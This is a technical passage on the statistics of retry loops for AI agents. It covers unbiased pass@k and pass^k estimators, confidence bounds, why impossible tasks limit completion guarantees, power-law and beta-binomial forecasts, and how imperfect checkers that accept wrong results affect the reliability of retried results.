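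Differences between types of task explain only part of the gap. In one attempt, USEagent solved 45.6% of the real software issues in one set but only 6% of the tasks that asked for a complete function. Applying the formula to each of the five task types separately and averaging the results lowers the prediction from 87% to 78%. The other 28 points must come mostly from differences between tasks of the same type. USEagent also ran at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most likely output and probably pushed p towards 0 or 1 on many tasks. One task type consists of 100 problems that other agents had failed to solve. USEagent solved 8% of them in one attempt, though it started from a faulty partial fix, which it often tried to build on instead of discarding.

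Other evaluations show the same pattern. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports results for two more coding agents after five attempts, and Chen and colleagues gave Codex 100 attempts at each problem.

| Agent | Attempts | Average for one attempt | Predicted from the average | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USEagent | 5 | 33.2% | 86.7% | 49.5% |
| OpenHands | 5 | 26.8% | 79.0% | 44.1% |
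| DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 34.4% | 87.9% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 | 5 | 63.5% | 99.4% | 76.2% |
| Codex | 100 | 28.8% | over 99.99% | 70.2% |

Newer models have the same problem on longer jobs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests coding agents on 280 chains of twenty requests, with eight independent attempts at each chain. The models completed between 39% and 67% of the chains per attempt. If every chain had even a 39% chance of success on each attempt, a model would be expected to complete about 98% of them at least once in eight attempts, but the actual results ranged from 60% to 84%. For 19 of the chains, no model succeeded in any of its eight attempts.

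Raising the average success rate may not help a retry loop much either. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on 507 business tasks before and after further training. The training raised the average in all five groups of tasks, for example from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support. With five attempts per task, the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and with twenty it had almost vanished. The training had mainly made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already solve. Both versions failed 35 of the tasks on every attempt.

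### Why no sample of tasks can establish a floor

A floor on p would remove the problem. If every task in scope had p of at least 0.3, for example, 20 attempts would be enough for any of them. But a sample of tasks cannot establish a floor for every task in scope.

Suppose that an evaluator can measure p exactly, draws N tasks at random and finds none with p = 0. If a share q of the population is impossible for the agent, the sample misses all of it with probability (1−q)^N. The earlier calculation for an unbroken run of successes therefore applies, with tasks in place of attempts, and at 95% confidence it gives

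q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N

For 200 tasks the limit is 1.5%. Even if 1% of the tasks in the population are impossible, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them.

The argument works for any proposed floor L. If all 200 sampled tasks have p ≥ L, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of the population lies below L. A random task then remains unfinished with probability at most

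0.015 + (1−L)^k

Retries reduce only the second term. Reducing the first term to 0.1% takes 2,995 tasks, the same number of consecutive successes needed to certify 99.9% reliability without retries. Real evaluations support even weaker guarantees, because no finite number of failures can distinguish p = 0 from a very small p.

Choosing the test tasks cleverly does not solve this in general. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) considers an evaluator who may choose each test based on earlier results. The tasks are all n-bit strings, and the model passes or fails each one. The evaluator may run T tests and must estimate, to within M, how many strings the model fails. No method can do this reliably if T(2M+1) is at most a quarter of the number of strings.

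Their proof compares a model that never fails with one that fails on a randomly placed block of 2M+1 consecutive strings. The tests miss the block with probability at least three quarters. When they miss it, both models produce the same results, and any estimate is wrong by more than M for at least one of them. With M = 0, an evaluator who has tested up to a quarter of all strings cannot reliably tell a perfect model from one that fails on a single string. Wu and colleagues prove the result for models that small logic circuits can compute and expect it to extend to neural networks.

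A floor therefore has to come from something besides sampling. If the scope is a short, fixed list, the evaluator can test every task on it. A known structure can also help, and Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which determine whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd. An incorrect parity function is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests would expose it. No comparable structure links an agent's failures on one software task to its failures on another.

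Averages over tasks are much easier to certify, because testing on independent random tasks is enough, regardless of the model's internals. The mean failure rate after k attempts, E[(1−p)^k], is such an average, so a benchmark can bound it directly.

### Estimating pass@k

For one task with per-attempt success probability p, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1−p)^k. For a population of tasks, pass@k is the average of this probability across the population. A retry loop that makes up to k attempts, restores the initial state before each one, and has a perfect checker leaves a randomly drawn task unfinished with probability 1 − pass@k.

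The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success. This is correct on average, but noisy. Chen and colleagues make n attempts, with n at least k (they used n = 200 and values of k up to 100). If c of the attempts succeed, the estimate for the task is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts, chosen from the n, that contain only failures. It is zero when there are fewer than k failures. With 3 successes in 10 attempts and k = 2, the fraction is 21/45, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45 ≈ 0.533.

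An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true value. The attempts in any particular group of k all fail with probability (1−p)^k. The fraction is an average over all such groups, counting 1 for a group with only failures and 0 for any other, so each group's expected value is (1−p)^k. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the groups overlap, so the fraction also has expected value (1−p)^k and is therefore unbiased.

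Chen and colleagues prove it by algebra. The expected value of the fraction is the sum, over c from 0 to n−k, of

[ C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) ] × C(n, c) p^c (1−p)^(n−c)

Writing out the factorials shows that C(n−c, k) C(n, c) / C(n, k) equals C(n−k, c). Taking (1−p)^k outside the sum leaves

(1−p)^k × Σ C(n−k, c) p^c (1−p)^(n−k−c)

The sum now contains all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n−k attempts, so it equals 1.

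The variance also follows from counting groups. Choose two groups of k attempts at random, and suppose that they have r attempts in common. Together they contain 2k−r different attempts, so both groups consist only of failures with probability (1−p)^(2k−r). If the groups were independent, this probability would be (1−p)^(2k). The variance is the average difference between the two, weighted by how often each overlap occurs:

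Var = Σ [ C(k, r) C(n−k, k−r) / C(n, k) ] × [ (1−p)^(2k−r) − (1−p)^(2k) ]

where r runs from 1 to k. Milletarì and Kundu derive this formula for pass^k (discussed below) and note that replacing p with 1−p gives the formula for pass@k. For p = 0.2 and k = 5, the true value of pass@5 is 0.672. With only five attempts, the estimate is always 0 or 1 and its standard deviation is 0.47. With 20 attempts, the standard deviation falls to 0.19.

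Because of this noise, Hariri and colleagues recommend against using pass@k to rank models, especially when k is close to n. They recommend ranking by the posterior mean instead, which with a uniform prior gives the same order as average success. On two mathematics contests, rankings by pass@k took about 70 and 49 attempts per question to converge to the 80-attempt ranking, while rankings by the posterior mean took about 44 and 27. However, that 80-attempt ranking was based on average success, which favours their method. The average is the wrong quantity for a completion guarantee, however quickly its ranking converges, and testing more tasks is a better response to noisy estimates of pass@k.

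### Two opposite errors from the same formula

The simpler plug-in estimate of pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, uses c/n as each task's success rate and is too low on average. By Jensen's inequality again, chance variation in c/n raises the average of (1 − c/n)^k above (1 − p)^k. The plug-in formula treats the k attempts as drawn with replacement from the n results, so the same failure can count several times.

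With p = 0.2, n = 10 and k = 5, the plug-in estimate averages 0.594, while the true value is 0.672. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. They also warn that a model can seem to improve only because someone sampled it more often.

This error underestimates a retry loop's chance of success, while putting a benchmark's overall average into the formula overestimates it, usually by much more. An evaluator has to compute the estimate for each task first and then average the estimates.

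An operator also needs pass@k measured at the settings the deployed loop will use, including temperature. Chen and colleagues found that higher temperatures, which make a model's outputs more varied, are better for larger k. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A report that gives each figure at its own best temperature therefore describes two differently configured agents.

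### pass@k and pass^k

The similarly named pass^k is the probability that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, which is p^k for one task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces it to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools and talk with users. Given c successes in n attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. The plug-in estimate, (c/n)^k, is too high on average.

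Pass@k is the relevant measure for a retry loop, because a checker catches each failure and the loop tries again. When nothing checks the result, or when a failure does damage that a later success cannot undo, pass^k is more relevant. It measures, for example, how often an agent would handle the same kind of customer request correctly k times in a row.

Together, the two measures show how widely p varies across tasks. DeepSWE-preview succeeded in all five attempts on 15.5% of its tasks, and Devstral-2 on 49.1%. If every task had the same p, their average success rates would imply 0.5% and 10.3%. Tasks that always succeed and tasks that never do are both more common than a single p would imply because many tasks have p near 0 or 1. Devstral-2 had no successes on 23.8% of tasks and mixed results on 27.1%, so within five attempts, retrying could make a difference on only about a quarter of the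 tasks.

Retrying can also be useless for a whole category of tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 54.2% and a pass^3 of 31.2%. On another group of 18, both were zero. For GPT-6-astra, the two measures were equal on one group, so the model either solved each task in all three attempts or failed it in all three, and the second and third attempts solved no additional tasks.

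### More attempts or more tasks

Repeated attempts at one task are not a substitute for more tasks. If an evaluator tests N tasks with n attempts each, the variance of the average success rate is

Var(p)/N + E[p(1−p)]/(nN)

The first term reflects differences between tasks, and the second reflects chance variation between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

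Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with simulated data for 20 tasks, drawing each task's p uniformly between 0 and 1. With 20 attempts per task, the average success rate was 0.4825. An evaluator who treated the 400 results as independent would compute a standard error of 0.025, but the correct figure is 0.073, almost three times as large. Chance within tasks contributes only 0.020, so even with unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks, the standard error would stay at about 0.071. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by computing one success rate per task, taking the standard deviation of those rates and dividing by √N. This accounts for both chance within tasks and variation between them, and it also works for estimates of pass@k.

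The larger standard error applies to claims about a population of tasks. For a claim about the same 20 tasks, the only uncertainty comes from chance variation between attempts at each task, and more attempts can make that as small as the evaluator likes. But operators rarely need an agent to repeat the benchmark tasks. The calculation assumes that the evaluator drew the tasks independently from the population. If someone picked them by hand, or if many of them come from the same few projects, extra attempts cannot correct for that.

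As the formula implies, the best way to estimate the average from a fixed number of attempts is to try as many tasks as possible once each. But the resulting average, like Baldur's 47.9%, can't show how useful retries are, because one failed attempt doesn't distinguish a difficult task from an impossible one.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, show that one result is weak evidence of a model's success probability on a task. Among questions that a model answered wrongly in a single sample, the true success probability ranged from 0 to 1. They also predicted pass@k for 500 mathematics questions by treating a single result as the model's success probability on that question. For the model Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error rose from 0.054 at k = 1 to 0.154 at k = 64. A simple predictor that used the model's internal activations, without sampling any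 answers, had an error of only 0.013 at k = 64. Such a predictor could help an operator decide which new tasks to give a large budget. It can't support a guarantee, though, because its output is a best guess rather than a lower bound.

### Estimating the mixture from a few attempts

When attempts are expensive, an evaluator may have many tasks but only a few results for each. The evaluator can still pool information across tasks by assuming a shape for the mixture. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) assumes a weighted combination of one to four beta distributions. It chooses the parameters that make the observed success counts most likely, and selects the number of components with a standard criterion that penalises complexity.

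For a single beta distribution with parameters a and b, the mean failure rate after k attempts is

E[(1−p)^k] = b/(a+b) × (b+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (b+k−1)/(a+b+k−1)

Each factor is the probability that the next attempt at a task fails, given that all earlier attempts failed. The factors rise towards 1 because repeated failure is evidence that the task is hard. For a combination of beta distributions, the result is the weighted average of the products for each distribution. The earlier Bayesian calculation for a single task multiplied 3/22, 4/23 and 5/24 in the same way, but with a prior the analyst chose. Here the data from all the tasks determine the prior.

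Tironi and colleagues tested the method on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks, using 80 recorded attempts per task as the reference. The method had an advantage when k was larger than the number of attempts the estimator could use. When there were at least k attempts per task, the unbiased estimators were more accurate in all six comparisons, and the researchers recommend using them wherever possible.

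The fitted mixture also gives approximate confidence intervals with no extra work. With 30 contest problems and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals for pass@60 contained the reference value for all 20 models tested, but they were 25 to 30 percentage points wide, since 30 tasks is a small sample for any method.

A guarantee based on such a fit depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A beta distribution gives no weight to p being exactly zero, so under the fit every unsolved task is difficult but solvable. The estimated failure rate therefore approaches zero as k grows, even if some tasks are impossible.

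### A worked example with 200 tasks

Suppose an evaluator draws 200 tasks at random from the population that an agent will serve, and the agent makes 10 independent attempts at each. Of the 2,000 attempts, 1,300 succeed, an average of 65%. The agent never solves 24 of the tasks. The full results are:

| Successes out of 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
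| Number of tasks | 24 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 24 | 31 | 50 |

The average predicts that ten attempts will leave 0.35^10 of the tasks unfinished, or about 0.003%. The data show 24 in 200, or 12%, about 4,000 times as many. For smaller budgets, the unbiased estimator uses all ten attempts at each task:

| Attempts allowed | Unfinished, predicted from the average | Unfinished, unbiased estimate |
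|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 12.0% |

A more careful estimate of the average would not help. The average has a standard error of 2.5 points, so its 95% lower bound is about 61%. With 61% in the formula, the failure rate is still 0.008%.

A proper bound comes from counting tasks instead of attempts. Each task gives one yes-or-no result, which is whether it remained unfinished after ten attempts. For a randomly drawn task, the probability of that is exactly E[(1−p)^10], and the 200 results are independent. The Clopper–Pearson method therefore applies, this time as an upper bound U on the failure rate:

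P(24 or fewer unfinished out of 200 | failure rate U) = 0.05

The solution is U = 0.1646. With 95% confidence, a loop of ten fresh attempts leaves a random task from this population unfinished at most 16.5% of the time. This bound holds for any mixture of tasks, even if some are impossible.

The bound also holds for larger budgets, since extra attempts can only reduce the failure rate. A smaller budget needs its own bound. For a budget of five attempts, each task's estimate is a fraction rather than a yes or no, so Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply. The Chernoff bound still applies and gives 21.8%. An evaluator who compares several budgets and chooses one after seeing the results has to divide α among the budgets.

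Fitting a mixture would have given a more favourable answer here. A single beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the estimated mixture has a = 0.71 and b = 0.38. It predicts that 7.9% of tasks remain unfinished after ten attempts, but the actual count is 12%. Tironi and colleagues' method could fit these data better, since it uses the full set of counts and can add components, but no model is needed when each task has ten attempts.

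The 16.5% is an average over tasks, so it is a weak guide to any particular one. The loop will almost certainly finish tasks like the 50 that succeeded every time, but it may never finish some of the 24 that failed all ten attempts. Those 24 could all be impossible, or they could all have p = 0.02, since ten failures in a row are likely for a task of either kind. If they all have p = 0.02, a hundred more attempts at each would finish about 21 of them.

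## Promising more attempts than were tested

An operator who has tested ten attempts per task may want the deployed loop to make a hundred. The unbiased estimator of pass@k can't be used for this, because it counts groups of k attempts among the n that the evaluator ran, and ten attempts contain no group of a hundred. The upper bound on the failure rate for ten attempts still holds for a hundred, but it doesn't show how far the failure rate falls. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that the evaluation data generally do not determine this, however many tasks the evaluator adds.

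### What n attempts per task determine

Suppose an evaluator could run n attempts at each of infinitely many random tasks. This would reveal the exact share of tasks with c successes, for every c from 0 to n. Each share is an average over the task mixture:

q_c = E[ C(n, c) p^c (1−p)^(n−c) ]

The expression in brackets expands to a polynomial in p of degree n. The shares therefore depend on the mixture only through its first n moments, E[p], E[p²] and so on up to E[p^n]. The shares also determine these moments. For example, E[p²] is the average share of pairs of attempts in which both succeed.

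The failure rate after k attempts depends on k moments:

E[(1−p)^k] = 1 − k E[p] + C(k, 2) E[p²] − … ± E[p^k]

If k is at most n, the evaluator has all k moments. If k is larger, the moments from n+1 to k are missing, and Singh and Singh show that for every such k there are two mixtures with identical test results but different failure rates. Testing more tasks makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise, but getting the missing moments requires more attempts per task.

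Some sets of moments are exceptions because they fit only one mixture. If E[p²] equals E[p]² exactly, p has no variance, so every task has the same p and the failure rate is (1−p)^k for all k. A finite sample cannot establish that the two are exactly equal.

### Three mixtures with the same results

Three attempts per task are enough to show the problem. Suppose that a quarter of the tasks have no successes, a quarter have one, a quarter have two and a quarter have three. At least three mixtures produce exactly these shares:

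| Task mixture | Unfinished after 20 attempts | After 100 attempts | Budget for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 4.8% | 0.99% | 999 |
| Half the tasks at p = 0.211, half at p = 0.789 | 0.43% | 0.0000000025% | 27 |
| One sixth at p = 0, two thirds at p = 0.5, one sixth at p = 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% | none is enough |

In the third mixture, the impossible sixth of the tasks never succeeds and an eighth of the middle group fails every attempt by chance, so 1/6 + 2/3 × 1/8 = 1/4 of the tasks have no successes. Exactly one success occurs on 2/3 × 3/8 = 1/4 of the tasks, and the shares with two and three successes follow by symmetry.

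The second and third mixtures are Gauss's two-point rule and Simpson's rule from numerical integration. Both rules integrate every cubic polynomial exactly, so they match the first three moments of the even spread. For any k above three, they give the lowest and highest failure rates, respectively, that are consistent with these results. Singh and Singh use the same idea with 64 attempts per task, matching the even spread with a mixture of finitely many values of p. The even spread's failure rate falls slowly, as 1/(k+1), while the mixture's eventually falls exponentially.

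### The range of possible failure rates on real data

Real benchmarks may be less ambiguous than these examples. To find out, Singh and Singh used data from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), in which two sizes of Llama-3 each attempted more than a hundred tasks per benchmark, 10,000 times per task. The benchmarks cover competition mathematics (MATH), school-level word problems (GSM8K) and programming contests (CodeContests).

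Singh and Singh treated each task's success rate over 10,000 attempts as its true p. They then calculated the results that infinitely many such tasks would give with only 16 or 64 attempts each. Finally, they found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 among all distributions of p across tasks that would produce those results.

| Model and tasks | Failure at k = 1,000 | Possible range from n = 16 | Possible range from n = 64 |
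|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.092% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.0029% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts per task, the highest possible failure rate on MATH is 183 times the lowest for the smaller model and over 2,600 times the lowest for the larger one. The ratio is 2.2 on GSM8K and 1.5 on CodeContests. Much of the ambiguity comes from tasks with a per-attempt success probability p between about 1/k and 1/n, here 0.1% to 6%. These tasks often look impossible because they have no successes in 16 attempts, but a loop with 1,000 attempts would finish most of them.

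But the share of tasks in that zone does not predict the width of the range. On GSM8K, all the failure at k = 1,000 comes from one task in the zone, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. The model solved every other task more than 20% of the time, so this one stands out clearly in the results. In an artificial test, Singh and Singh changed only the easy tasks, and the relative width of the range at n = 16 varied by a factor of 28.

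The narrow ranges at n = 64 assume that the evaluator knows exactly what share of tasks has each number of successes. For two of the four configurations, even 50-digit arithmetic was too imprecise for the calculation. A benchmark of 128 tasks gives these shares to about two digits, so a real evaluation would leave a wider range. The narrow ranges therefore don't show that a few dozen attempts per task are enough.

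### A bound from the tasks that were never solved

For a finite sample, Singh and Singh give a certificate that assumes nothing about the shape of the mixture. Let X = (1−p)^n, the probability that n attempts at a task all fail. Its average over the mixture is q₀, the share of tasks that would have no success in n attempts. The probability that k attempts all fail is (1−p)^k = X^(k/n).

Since X is at most 1 and k/n is at least 1, X^(k/n) is at most X. The failure rate after k attempts is therefore at most q₀. In the other direction, the curve x^(k/n) bends upwards, so Jensen's inequality makes the average of X^(k/n) at least q₀^(k/n). The evaluator does not know q₀ but can count the tasks that were never solved and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval [a, b] for it. With the same confidence level,

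a^(k/n) ≤ E[(1−p)^k] ≤ b

In the 200-task example, the agent failed all ten attempts on 24 tasks, which gives a two-sided 95% interval for q₀ of 7.8% to 17.3%. For k = 100, the exponent is 10, so the failure rate is between about 9 × 10^−12 and 17.3%. An operator who needs only the upper bound can use the one-sided 16.5% given earlier. That bound is the same for a hundred attempts as for ten, so the operator runs up to ten times as many attempts but can't promise a lower failure rate.

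The two ends correspond to extreme explanations of the unsolved tasks. The failure rate stays at q₀ if they are all impossible, and it falls to q₀^(k/n) if every task in the population has the same p. The other results are evidence against both extremes, but the certificate doesn't use them. For example, seven of the 200 tasks had one success and seven had two, so some tasks are hard but possible, and a few such tasks should have had no successes by chance. If the observed counts are close to their expected values, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the expected number of possible tasks with no successes is at least (n−1)/(2n) × 7²/7, or about three. That still leaves 21 tasks that might be impossible.

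The certificate's upper bound is also far above the true rate on real benchmarks. In simulated evaluations with 16 attempts per task, the typical bound at k = 1,000 was 41.7% for the smaller model on MATH, where the true rate was 6.7%, and 4.3% on GSM8K, where the true rate was 0.21%.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives a method that uses all the counts. It finds the lowest and highest pass@k among all mixtures that fit the observed counts to within chance error. The stated confidence holds for any number of tasks and attempts. However, Ye finds that when k is much larger than n, the data support only a lower bound on pass@k. If any task remains unsolved, the upper bound is close to 1, because that task may still have a small positive p. A completion guarantee needs only the lower bound. But Ye's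 intervals describe the benchmark's own tasks, and a claim about a wider population must also allow for the choice of tasks.

More attempts at the unsolved tasks are often the best remedy. The evaluator can find out which of the 200 tasks remain unfinished after 100 attempts by testing only the 24 that the agent has not yet solved. These need up to 90 more attempts each, or 2,160 in total, about as many as the original evaluation. If 12 of them are still unsolved, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound for a budget of 100 attempts is 9.5%. If the agent solves all 24, the bound is 1.5%.

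### Power laws

Researchers who want a forecast without running all k attempts have to assume something about the mixture. The best-known assumption comes from Brown and colleagues' data, in which success kept rising with more attempts. On a set of real software issues, one model went from 15.9% solved with one attempt to 56% with 250. Brown and colleagues describe many of their curves with the formula

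pass@k ≈ exp(−A k^(−β))

where A and β are positive constants for each model and benchmark. When k is large, the failure rate is then roughly A k^(−β), a power law. Some curves do not fit well, most clearly those for formal mathematical proofs. The researchers also fitted the formula to the whole range of attempts, so a good fit does not show that the first few attempts could have predicted the rest.

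A power law is surprising at first, because (1−p)^k falls exponentially for any single task. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain it by the very hard tasks. Suppose the density of tasks near p = 0 is C p^(β−1). For small p, (1−p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the failure rate for large k is about

∫ C p^(β−1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(β) k^(−β)

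where Γ is the gamma function. As k grows, the loop finishes the easier tasks and the remaining failures come from ever smaller values of p. The researchers also prove the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in k requires a density of this form near zero.

The failure rate falls slowly under a power law. If β is 0.5, reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many attempts. But the forecast rate still approaches zero, because a density of this form has no tasks at exactly p = 0.

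The power law does not always hold. When other researchers repeatedly tried to make language models answer harmful requests, failures for one Llama 3 model fell faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard cases. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers choose tasks of varied difficulty, and partly because researchers find such patterns interesting. An operator's own tasks may not follow a power law.

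An evaluator also cannot determine the constants C and β from the results of n attempts. Singh and Singh construct two mixtures with identical results, one with β = 1 and the other with β = 2. They also construct a pair for n = 64 with the same β but values of C that differ by a factor of five, so one mixture's eventual failure rate is five times the other's.

### Beta–Binomial forecasts

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual way of fitting power laws, which is to draw a straight line through estimates of pass@k on logarithmic axes. Those estimates all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some are much noisier than others. If the failure rate is the sum of a large term that falls as 1/k and a small one that falls as 1/√k, the first can also hide the second in a short evaluation,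 even though the second dominates in a long deployment. In their tests, the fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

Their alternative fits a single beta distribution to the success counts, as Tironi and colleagues' method does, but distributes the attempts unevenly. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and ties are broken in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. Hard tasks therefore get more of the attempts, and these tasks determine the failure rate at large k.

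There is a good case for such forecasts. Kazdan and colleagues compared predictions for up to 1,000 attempts with the actual results from 10,000 attempts per task, and their method came closest across the models and datasets they tested. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. The assumption-free range is often too wide to help an operator choose between a budget of 50 attempts and one of 500. A forecast that has worked on similar tasks gives at least a reasonable starting point. Singh and Singh accept this too, but they object to presenting a forecast as if the data had established it.

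The method assumes that attempts are independent and that every task has a per-attempt success probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Kazdan and colleagues tested what happens when the second assumption is false by simulating a set of tasks, half with p = 0.3 and half impossible. With equal numbers of attempts per task, the forecast was too optimistic because the method could not distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. Uneven sampling corrected this quickly. In general, though, even with unlimited data, the forecast only converges to the failure rate implied by the best-fitting beta distribution, which may differ from the true rate.

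In their calibration, Singh and Singh fitted a beta distribution to the exact results for n = 64 and forecast the failure rate at k = 1,000. The forecasts for both MATH configurations and CodeContests were somewhat too high, which is the safe direction. For the larger model on MATH, for example, the forecast was 4.3%, while the estimate from all 10,000 attempts was 3.0%. On GSM8K, however, the forecast was 0.001%, while the full data gave 0.21%, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 0.38%. Even the bottom of that interval is more than 85 times the forecast.

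The single hard task causes this error. The other 126 are all fairly easy, and a smooth curve fitted to them puts almost no weight near p = 0.001. An operator with a target of ε = 0.001 would have expected 1,000 attempts to bring the failure rate down to a hundredth of the target, but the true rate was twice the target. Singh and Singh used equal numbers of attempts per task, and uneven sampling would probably have reduced the error by giving the hard task many more attempts. But a population can contain isolated hard tasks that the evaluator's sample missed, and no allocation of attempts within the sample can reveal those.

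The 200-task example shows how much the choice of assumption matters. All four of these figures for k = 100 use the same data:

| Assumption about the task mixture | Unfinished after 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| The beta distribution fitted earlier | 1.6% |
| A power law through the estimates for 5 and 10 attempts | 5.6% |
| The 24 unsolved tasks are all impossible | about 12% |
| None (95% upper bound) | at most 16.5% |

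### What remains as the budget grows

For any task with p above zero, (1−p)^k goes to zero as k grows. For a task with p = 0, it is always 1. The average over the mixture therefore tends to the share of tasks that are impossible for the agent:

E[(1−p)^k] → P(p = 0)

A loop with no attempt limit finishes a random task with probability 1 − P(p = 0), where P(p = 0) is the share of impossible tasks, so it finishes with probability one only if that share is zero. The never-solved certificate gives an upper bound on the share, because its upper end b does not depend on k. In the 200-task example, this bound is 16.5%. The bound is never zero, because even if the agent solves all N tasks, the 95% limit is about 3/N. Evaluation data therefore cannot establish that a loop will finish with probability one.

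The data also cannot show that some tasks are impossible, because the certificate's lower end, a^(k/n), goes to zero as k grows. In the CodeContests data, the larger model failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 problems. The failure rate at k = 1,000 is 71.3% if all 87 are impossible and 68.3% if each has a 0.005% chance of being solved per attempt.

Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually produce a correct answer to every problem. In practice, this condition often fails. For CodeContests, they discarded the least likely tokens (words or parts of words) at each step, which is a common setting, and limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so many programs had a probability of exactly zero. Even where the condition holds, data are still needed, because neither this argument nor Hart and colleagues' result for finite systems gives a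 number of attempts that would be enough.

More attempts may not help when the task itself is faulty. The larger model solved all but one of the original 128 GSM8K problems at least once in 10,000 attempts. The remaining problem asks for a gambler's average loss over three races, which is $3.50, but the answer key gives $3. The smaller model sometimes matched the key, evidently by making a mistake. The public release of the data, *Monkey Business* by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, omits this problem, so Singh and Singh's GSM8K results cover 127 tasks, all of which the larger model solved at least once. If the problem had been included and the larger model could never match the key, the failure rate at k = 1,000 would be about 1.0% instead of 0.21%, and no number of attempts could bring it below 0.78%.

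## When the checker accepts failed attempts

The calculations so far assumed that the checker judges every attempt correctly. A real retry loop stops when its checker accepts a result, whether or not the result is right. A false acceptance is a failed attempt that the checker accepts. If evaluators count successes with an imperfect checker, they measure how often it accepts, not how often the agent succeeds. A budget based on that rate guarantees only that the loop will end with something the checker accepts.

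### The chance that an accepted result is correct

Suppose the checker accepts a correct attempt with probability s and an incorrect one with probability f. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability ps, and incorrect and accepted with probability (1−p)f. The total chance of acceptance is

a = ps + (1−p)f

If the attempts are independent, the loop stops at attempt t with probability (1−a)^(t−1) × a, because the checker must first reject t−1 attempts. It stops there with a correct result with probability (1−a)^(t−1) × ps. The ratio of the two does not depend on t, so whenever the loop stops,

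P(correct, given accepted) = ps / (ps + (1−p)f)

With p = 0.3, s = 0.95 and f = 0.1, this is 0.285/0.355, or about 80%. Retries make it more likely that the loop returns something, but they don't make the returned result more likely to be correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the combined formula for k attempts:

P(accepted and correct) = (ps/a) × (1 − (1−a)^k)

| Attempts allowed | Correct result | Wrong result | No result |
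|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 58.7% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| 10 | 79.3% | 19.5% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 80.2% | 19.7% | 0.1% |

An operator who mistook the 35.5% acceptance rate for p would choose 16 attempts for ε = 0.001. The loop would return a result 99.9% of the time, but about one in five of those results would be wrong.

Rejecting correct work does much less harm. With f = 0 and s = 0.95, the loop needs 21 attempts instead of the 20 needed with a perfect checker. False acceptances limit the share of accepted results that are correct, and allowing more attempts does not raise that limit. For 99.9% of accepted results to be correct at p = 0.3, f has to be below about 0.04%.

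### Retries on hard and impossible tasks

On harder tasks, a smaller share of the results this checker accepts are correct, only 9% at p = 0.01. On an impossible task, every accepted result is wrong, and the loop returns one within k attempts with probability 1 − (1−f)^k. With f = 0.1, that is 10% for one attempt, 88% for 20 and 99.5% for 50. An operator who allows one attempt would probably learn that the agent had failed, while one who allows 50 would almost certainly get a wrong result that the loop reports as finished.

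An evaluation that uses this checker cannot distinguish the impossible task from one with p = 0.1. In the earlier example, the agent never solved 24 of 200 tasks. If all 24 are impossible and the deployed checker has f = 0.1, ten attempts at each will produce false completions on about 16 of them. The share of tasks that the loop reports as unfinished then falls from 12% to about 4%.

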